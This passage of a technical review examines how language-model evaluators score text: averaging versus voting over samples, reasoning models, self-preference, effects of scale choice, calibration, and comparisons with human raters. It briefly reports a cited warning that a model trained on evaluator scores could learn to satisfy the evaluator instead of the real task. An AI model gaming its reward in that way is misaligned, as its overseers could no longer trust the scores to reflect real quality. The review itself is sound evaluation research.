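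The remedy is to sample $m$ separate analyses, get a score from each, and average the scores. Drawing 20 scores after the same analysis would only estimate the mean score for that analysis, 4.05 or 6.95, more precisely.

Yamauchi and colleagues in effect tested this remedy, since each of their five samples contained new feedback. In the table above, averaging the five scores raised the correlation by 0.020 to 0.031 over a single greedy score, depending on the prompt. With the full prompt, the gain was 0.031 with feedback and 0.028 without it, so reasoning did not make averaging less useful in that test.

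Their consistency figures fit the idea that the spread moves from the final score to the analyses. With the full prompt, Krippendorff's alpha across the five scores was 0.908 with feedback and 0.912 without. The scores varied about as much between runs when GPT-4o reasoned as when it did not. If GPT-4o's distribution also narrowed after each piece of feedback, as it did on RewardBench, most of that variation must have come from differences in the feedback. (Yamauchi and colleagues did not measure the distributions directly.)

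Reasoning sometimes also makes repeated scores more consistent. On BiGGen-Bench, when the prompt had a reference answer but no criteria, alpha rose from 0.818 without feedback to 0.909 with it. Alpha rose more, from 0.647 to 0.869, on EvalBiasBench without a reference answer. EvalBiasBench is a set of instructions with correct answers and answers designed to exploit evaluators' biases. When scores are more consistent, averaging has less noise to remove. In the BiGGen-Bench test without criteria, it added only 0.020 with feedback, compared with 0.063 without.

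Chiang and Lee also used averaging, taking the mean of 20 scores that each followed a separate analysis. They give no result for a single analysis, so we can't tell from their figures how much the averaging contributed. They do show that analyze-rate depends less on temperature than G-Eval's prompt does. When the temperature was lowered from 1 to 0.3, analyze-rate's correlation with human ratings of coherence fell from 0.635 to 0.589, while G-Eval's fell from 0.450 to 0.356. This may be because an analysis contains many tokens, so two analyses can diverge and lead to different scores even at a low temperature.

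Token probabilities matter less when the evaluator reasons. Suppose the total standard deviation of the score is 0.82 points and the standard deviation after one analysis is 0.31, as the RewardBench figures would suggest if reasoning did not change the total. Disagreement between analyses then accounts for about 86% of the variance. These are the standard errors of an average over $m$ analyses:

| Analyses per text | Using the printed scores | Using token probabilities after each analysis |
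|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Reading the token probabilities after each analysis reduces the error by only about 7%, so a user of GPT-6 Astra, which does not provide them, would lose little. The user would still have to pay for several analyses.

Rate-explain avoids that problem because the score comes before the explanation. The token probabilities therefore don't depend on a particular analysis, and one call is enough to compute the exact mean. Chiang and Lee estimated their averages by sampling, but the prompt would work the same way with token probabilities.

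### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of reasoning, often called thinking, before they answer. Evidence is mixed on whether thinking improves their judgments, and the tests more often combine repeated judgments by voting than by averaging.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether evaluators can rank replies by how well they follow an instruction. People had checked each reply against a list of the instruction's requirements, such as a word limit or a required style. In one version of the task, the evaluator gets that list and answers yes or no for each requirement. A reply's score is the share of requirements it meets. In the other version, the evaluator compares whole replies two at a time.

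They turned thinking off for two models, and separately took majority votes over several judgments with thinking on. The table gives Kendall's tau with the human rankings:

| Evaluator and task | No thinking | Thinking, one judgment | Vote of 3 | Vote of 5 | Vote of 7 | Vote of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B, checklist | 0.253 | 0.285 | 0.298 | 0.296 | 0.298 | 0.294 |
| Qwen-3-32B, whole replies | 0.106 | 0.129 | 0.147 | 0.165 | 0.163 | 0.158 |
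| GLM-4.6, checklist | 0.284 | 0.422 | 0.460 | 0.484 | 0.484 | 0.480 |
| GLM-4.6, whole replies | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.297 | 0.302 | 0.304 | 0.293 |

Thinking helped in all four rows, and voting over three to seven judgments helped further. Most of the benefit of voting came from the first three to five votes, and nine votes did slightly worse than seven in every row. Neither model came close to the tau of 0.755 for people who repeated the checklist task, regardless of the number of votes.

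Thinking had a large effect on GLM-4.6 with a checklist, which seems to conflict with the BiGGen-Bench results, where reasoning added nothing once GPT-4o had clear criteria. The type of criterion may explain the difference. An evaluator can't easily check a word limit without counting, however clearly the prompt states it. This is a guess, because Wen and colleagues do not break down the effect of thinking by type of requirement.

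Wen and colleagues tested only votes, but a mean might do better on the checklist task. Suppose one reply meets a requirement in all seven judgments, and another in only four of the seven. A vote counts the requirement as met in both cases, while the mean gives 1.00 and 0.57 and so keeps a possible difference in quality.

Thinking made almost no difference in *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026). The evaluators read plans in which an AI agent calls a series of software tools, and scored each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on the choice of tools, the structure of the inputs, the order of the calls and the coverage of the request. With QwQ-32B as the evaluator, turning thinking on changed the agreement score by at most 0.3 points out of 100 in each of 24 comparisons. These covered four plan-writing models, three difficulty levels, and prompts with and without the correct plan.

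This is weak evidence about agreement with people. Verma and colleagues compared QwQ-32B's scores with those of a program that checks each plan against a known correct one, and they tested thinking with only one evaluator. The prompt also required a one-sentence justification for each score, so QwQ-32B wrote some reasoning even with thinking off. The measure also rewards leniency. An evaluator that gave every plan full marks would have an agreement score equal to the program's average score for the plans, which is high when most of the plans are correct.

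### When more votes make the result worse

Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied verdicts in which a reasoning model can choose reply A, reply B or a tie. They report that the verdict probabilities are "sharply peaked" after the model finishes thinking, much as Wang and colleagues found for scores, so they sampled several chains of thought and counted the verdicts.

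A majority vote treats 7 votes to 5 the same as 12 to 0. Their alternative uses the size of the majority and the number of ties. With $c^+$ votes for A, $c^-$ for B and $c^0$ ties among $n$ votes, it computes

$$s = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{c^+ + 1}{c^- + 1}, \qquad t = \log\frac{c^0 + 1}{n + 1}$$

and then the probabilities of the three outcomes:

$$p(A) = \frac{e^{\beta s}}{K}, \qquad p(B) = \frac{e^{-\beta s}}{K}, \qquad p(\text{tie}) = \frac{e^{\eta_0 + \gamma t}}{K}$$

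Here $K$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The method fits $\beta$, $\eta_0$ and $\gamma$ on a small set of labelled pairs, usually 50 to 100. It then picks the outcome with the lowest expected error, counting a reversed preference as twice as bad as a mistake about a tie.

With parameters near the averages that Dadkhahi and colleagues fitted for math questions, the probability of a tie is about 0.83 when the votes are 7 to 5 for A and none are for a tie. When the votes are 12 to 0 for A, the probability is about 0.59 for A and 0.41 for a tie. The method's verdict is therefore a tie for the first pair and A for the second, while a majority vote gives A for both.

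They tested both rules with Gemini 2.5 Flash on RewardBench 2. About half of the pairs in most of its categories are ties, meaning that both replies are acceptable or both are not. The table gives the share of pairs each rule got right, along with the share that an evaluator would get right by always answering "tie":

| Category | Always "tie" | Vote of 4 | Vote of 12 | Fitted rule, 4 votes | Fitted rule, 12 votes |
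|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 53.3% | 45.0% | 42.4% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Focus | 49.5% | 62.9% | 62.6% | 68.5% | 72.5% |
| Math | 49.8% | 65.8% | 63.5% | 70.9% | 72.3% |
| Precise instruction following | 50.0% | 55.6% | 53.0% | 57.2% | 60.5% |
| Safety | 49.8% | 65.0% | 63.0% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| Ties | 71.6% | 84.4% | 84.2% | 90.5% | 91.8% |

Going from four votes to 12 made the majority vote less accurate in every category, and the same happened with two other reasoning models. The fitted rule improved each time. On factuality, the majority vote produced ties for only about 6% of pairs, although 53% were ties. More votes can't correct that, because they only make the model's usual verdict more likely to win. The fitted rule's advantage comes partly from learning how common ties are, and on factuality it was only 3 points better than always answering "tie".

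Voting did improve with more samples on two sets of translations, where people supplied the correct answers. For Chinese to English, its accuracy rose from 51.5% with four votes to 53.9% with 12, and the fitted rule's rose from 58.3% to 60.7%. Dadkhahi and colleagues also compared the fitted rule with each of eight human raters, using the majority verdict of the other raters as the correct answer. With two samples, the rule agreed with that verdict more often than four of the raters did, and with 12 samples, more often than seven did.

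They did not test a plain mean. If a vote for A counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a vote for B as −1, a 7-to-5 vote has a mean of 0.17 and a 12-to-0 vote has a mean of 1. A rule that calls a pair a tie when its mean is close to zero would also distinguish these two cases, and it would have one threshold to fit instead of three parameters. But unlike the fitted rule, the mean can't distinguish six votes for each reply from 12 votes for a tie.

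## Which errors remain after averaging?

Averaging reduces errors that vary from one answer to the next. An error that recurs in every answer, such as an inflated score for text that a language model wrote, remains no matter how many samples are averaged.

### A preference for model-written summaries

Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval for this preference themselves. They used pairs of news summaries that people had compared in an earlier project, with one summary in each pair written by a freelance writer and the other by GPT-3.5. They sorted the pairs by whether people preferred the human summary, preferred GPT-3.5's, or found them equally good. They then scored every summary using G-Eval with GPT-4 and compared the average scores.

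G-Eval gave GPT-3.5's summaries a higher average score than human summaries in all three groups, including the one where people preferred the human summaries. The scores partly followed human opinion, since human summaries scored higher where people preferred them than where people preferred GPT-3.5's. The gaps were small, with all averages between about 3.75 and 4.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that good summaries are hard to rank, and even the human judges barely agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07, where 0 is chance level). The other is that GPT-4 may grade summaries using the same idea of a good summary that GPT-3.5 uses to write them.

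The low agreement among the human raters explains only part of the result. If their preferences were mostly noise, the three groups would contain much the same mix of summaries, and any lead for GPT-3.5 would appear in all of them. But noise can't explain why GPT-3.5 had a lead. The lead is also hard to call a mistake, because an alpha of 0.07 gives little basis for deciding which summaries were better. And since GPT-4 was grading another model's writing, the test can't show whether GPT-4 favours its own. Liu and colleagues call the study preliminary.

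If GPT-4's preference for GPT-3.5's summaries is an error, averaging more samples makes the wrong ranking more likely. Suppose people slightly prefer a human summary, but GPT-4's true average score is 3.8 for that summary and 3.9 for GPT-3.5's, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for a single answer. GPT-3.5's summary then scores higher about 74% of the time with 20 samples of each, counting ties as half, and about 92% of the time with 100. Liu and colleagues also warn against using such scores as a training reward, because a model could learn to satisfy the evaluator's criteria instead of the task's real ones.

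Newer models show a weak hint of a similar preference. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models check 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro against the known correct answers. In 97% of its mistakes, Gemini 3.7 Flash had accepted a wrong answer, compared with 68% for all ten models combined. The researchers suggest that this may be related to self-preference. But GLM-5.3, from a different developer, accepted a wrong answer in 87% of its mistakes, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may simply be lenient.

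### Changing the scale can shift every score

In the rating experiment described earlier, Vaugrante and Hagendorff also measured bias, the average difference between a model's scores and the human ratings after conversion to a 1-to-7 scale. Switching between their four scales while keeping everything else the same changed this bias by up to 0.93 points, or 15.5% of the range.

That figure is an extreme case from the toxicity ratings, where the average effect of changing the scale was 0.19 points. Most of the effect came from the scale of −3 to 3. Without that scale, the largest shift for toxicity was 0.29 points. For sentiment, the largest shift was 0.24 points even with all four scales.

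Vaugrante and Hagendorff think models read the 0 on the −3 to 3 scale as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. A harmless sentence should get −3 for toxicity. If a model gives it a 0 because it seems neutral, the conversion turns that 0 into a 4, which the human raters' instructions define as moderately toxic. Repeating the question would not help, because the model would probably read the scale the same way each time. Longer prompts that described the scores reduced the problem.

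Agreement with people stayed high despite these shifts. For toxicity, the average Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.91 and 0.94, depending on how detailed the prompt was. Alpha falls when one set of raters scores consistently higher than the other, but a shift of a few tenths of a point has little effect when the sentences range from harmless to hateful. Correlations don't change if every score moves by the same amount.

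Such a shift is harmless if the user only wants to pick the best of several texts with the same evaluator, prompt and scale, but it can change which texts reach a pass mark. Suppose people rate five replies 3.2, 3.6, 3.8, 4.1 and 4.6, and the pass mark is 4. If an evaluator scores each reply 0.3 points too high, its scores correlate perfectly with the human ratings, but three replies pass instead of two.

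The choice of rating scale also matters when comparing studies. If one team measures a chatbot's toxicity on a scale of 1 to 7 and another measures a different chatbot's on a scale of −3 to 3, a difference of 0.3 points could come entirely from the scales.

Pass-or-fail verdicts can shift in a similar way. When the ten models checked Gemini's answers, their accuracy was 96.6% with the shortest prompt and 96.0% with the longest, but the share of their mistakes that came from accepting a wrong answer fell from 81% to 52%. Two studies could therefore report almost the same accuracy for evaluators that differ a lot in strictness.

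### Averaging over different models

Combining different models can cancel some errors that repeated samples from one model would share. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that each model tended to rate either too high or too low on both tasks. They averaged the biases of three evaluators at a time and compared the result with the bias of a single evaluator:

| What differs between the three evaluators | Reduction in bias, sentiment | Reduction in bias, toxicity |
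|---|---|---|
| Model, with prompt and scale free to vary | 37.0% | 34.6% |
| Model only | 27.9% | 18.6% |

Using one model with three different scales reduced toxicity bias by 25.2%, but by only 4.6% without the −3 to 3 scale. The study did not test repeated samples from one model with the same prompt and scale.

The gains from mixing models are small in absolute terms, because a single evaluator's average bias was only 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity. The gains also depend on the models erring in opposite directions. Biases of +0.2 and −0.1 average to +0.05, but biases of +0.2 and +0.1 average to +0.15, which is no better than picking one of the two at random. A panel of models will also favour model-written text if most models do.

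### Is the evaluator's spread like disagreement among people?

An evaluator that splits its probability between a 3 and a 4 might seem to be predicting that people would disagree. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, compared the two kinds of spread directly. For each text, they took the share of people who gave each score, $p_i$, and the probability that the model gave to the same score, $q_i$, and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

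$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical. It becomes large when people use a score that the model treats as nearly impossible. These are the results on SummEval, including two open models that they also trained on human ratings:

| Evaluator | Before training | Trained on the most common human score | Trained on the full human distribution |
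|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.23 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 2.82 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.94 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.60 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The untrained models predicted the spread of human ratings less accurately than an evaluator that ignored the summary and gave each of the five scores a probability of 20%. Such an evaluator would have a divergence of at most $\log 5$, or 1.61, and all four figures before training are higher. They would still be higher if Chen and colleagues used base-2 logarithms, which would raise the limit to 2.32.

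Some of the divergence may come from how Chen and colleagues measured it. They read only the five most probable tokens, so a score missing from that list may have been treated as almost impossible. They also combined ratings from SummEval's crowd workers and experts, two groups whose average scores hardly correlate, so the human distributions are probably wider than the experts' alone.

The average can be right even when the divergence is large. Suppose two people give a summary a 3, four give it a 4 and two give it a 5, while the model gives those scores probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Both averages are 4, but the divergence is 1.27. Twenty samples from the model would usually all be 4s, although half of the people chose 3 or 5. Agreement between samples is therefore poor evidence that people would agree.

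### When more samples make an evaluator overconfident

Repeated samples can also give a misleading estimate of how likely a verdict is to be right. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had open models compare the same two replies 5 to 30 times, and treated the share of votes for a reply as the model's confidence in it. If a model is well calibrated, its verdicts with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

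For most models, calibration was best with about 10 samples, and the models tended to become overconfident with more. It is unclear why. More samples give a better estimate of how often the evaluator would choose a reply, but that can differ from how often the choice is right. For example, if an evaluator chose the longer reply 95% of the time when the longer reply was better only 70% of the time, more samples would bring the estimate closer to 95%.

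With sampling, the Llama models were overconfident and the Qwen models were underconfident on JudgeBench, a set of reply pairs in which one reply is correct, so no single adjustment would correct both.

Radharapu and colleagues corrected the confidence using labels. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula that takes the evaluator's internal activations and estimates the probability that its verdict is right. The training data were 4,000 verdicts on pairs with a known correct answer or human preference. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better:

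| Evaluator | JudgeBench, majority vote | JudgeBench, probe | RewardBench, majority vote | RewardBench, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.171 | 0.119 | 0.059 | 0.145 |
| Llama 70B | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.198 | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe did better on JudgeBench and worse on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probe's caution, which hurts performance more on an easy test where the evaluators are usually right. The probe wasn't trained on either test, so the RewardBench results also show that a correction learned on one set of texts may not suit another.

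### Correcting averaged scores with human ratings

Human ratings can also correct averaged scores. AutoCalibrate uses them to choose the criteria in the prompt. Another option is to keep the prompt unchanged and fit a formula that converts the evaluator's average score into an estimate of the human rating.

Here is an invented example. G-Eval scores five texts, and ten people rate each of them:

| Text | G-Eval average | Average human rating | Corrected score |
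|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| B | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| C | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| D | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| E | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

G-Eval's averages are too high and too close together. The straight line with the smallest squared error is

$$\text{corrected score} = 2 \times \text{G-Eval average} - 4.6$$

The correction reduces the typical error from 0.80 points to 0.12. A new text with an average of 3.9 has a corrected score of 3.2. If the pass mark is 3.5, the text would pass before the correction but fail after it, and more samples would not have revealed this.

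A real correction needs far more than five texts, plus separate texts to test it on. It also needs refitting whenever the model, prompt or scale changes, because any of these changes can shift the scores.

A rising straight line keeps every text in the same order, so the correlations with human ratings stay exactly as they were. It can't separate tied texts or repair a wrong ranking. To correct a preference for model-written text, the formula needs to know who wrote each text:

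$$\text{corrected score} = a + b \times \text{average} + c \times w$$

Here $w$ is 1 for a model-written text and 0 for a human-written one. If people rate model-written texts 0.3 points lower than human-written texts with the same G-Eval average, the fit gives $c = -0.3$. This correction can change the ranking, but it requires human ratings for both kinds of text and works only for errors the user thought to include.

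### SLMEval's comparison with G-Eval

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *SLMEval*, used human preferences in a different way. They wanted to rank about ten language models that wrote messages for a to-do list app: a daily pep talk, and suggestions for organizing tasks. They collected 360 human comparisons for each kind of message. These are the correlations between each evaluator's ranking of the models and the human ranking:

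| Evaluator | Pep talks, rho | Pep talks, tau | Suggestions, rho | Suggestions, tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval, single scores | 0.41 | 0.35 | −0.55 | −0.40 |
| G-Eval, averaged scores | 0.19 | 0.10 | −0.53 | −0.37 |
| SLMEval | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

For suggestions, G-Eval tended to rank the models in the opposite order to people, and averaging hardly changed that. For pep talks, averaging lowered both correlations. But with only about ten models to rank, Spearman's rho has to reach roughly 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of these results, including SLMEval's, is that high.

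The comparison also favours SLMEval. A small Llama model scores two replies from 1 to 10, and SLMEval multiplies each score by a weight for the model that wrote the reply. Model $i$ beats model $j$ if

$$p_i S_{ij} > p_j S_{ji}$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the score for model $i$'s reply in that comparison and $p_i$ is its weight. The weights come from human preferences between the same models. If the evaluator gave every reply a 7, the weights alone would decide the ranking, and it would still resemble the human one. Daynauth and colleagues do not describe keeping some human comparisons aside for testing, so part of SLMEval's agreement with people may come from having used the answers.

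SLMEval predicted 58.8% of human preferences on FairEval, a public set of chatbot replies, compared with 45% for G-Eval. This is some evidence that human labels help outside the app. But SLMEval's weights apply to a whole model, so it can't correct G-Eval's score for a particular summary.

### Comparing an evaluator with a human rater

Researchers often compare how closely an evaluator agrees with the average of several human raters to how closely the raters agree with each other. This can make the evaluator look better than it is, because the average is less noisy than a single rater's scores.

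Suppose any two raters correlate at $r$. One rater's correlation with the average of $k$ others is then

$$r_k = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)r}}$$

For naturalness on Topical-Chat, where $r$ is about 0.49, Liu and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.549 between G-Eval with GPT-4 and the average of the three raters. This is higher than $r$ but lower than the roughly 0.60 that a fourth human rater would reach by this formula. The comparison is rough because the two published correlations may group the replies differently.

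He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured this effect in software engineering. They held out one human rater at a time and compared that person's ratings with the median of the others' ratings, as they did for the evaluator. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for Java code that nine students rated for readability, and for commit messages (short notes that describe a change to a program) with six raters each:

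| Task and evaluator | Evaluator and median | Humans with each other | Held-out human and median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, Mistral Large | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Whether the message describes the change, GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Whether the message explains the reason, GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The same, for the half with most disagreement | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

On readability, Mistral Large did worse than a held-out human in a fair comparison, although it appears to beat people in an unfair one. The shortfall was not statistically significant, as there were only 124 pieces of code. The formula also gives 0.40 for a rater compared with eight others when $r$ is 0.23. That formula describes correlations with an average, though, whereas He and colleagues used alpha and medians.

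GPT-4 still has a small lead in the last row, but it is not significant. Choosing texts because the raters disagreed about them also automatically lowers the human figure. For summaries of Java code that the raters disagreed about, He and colleagues put a human rater in the evaluator's place and used the other two raters as the panel. That rater "beat" the panel by 0.48, while GPT-4-turbo beat it by only 0.26.

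Newer models did not reliably do better. When judging whether a commit message explains the reason for a change, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.64, even after averaging three runs per message. GPT-4 scored 0.75 and the held-out human scored 0.78. Two methods that combine several judgments from GPT-5.4-mini matched a held-out human on readability, scoring 0.52 and 0.46, but fell well short on commit messages.
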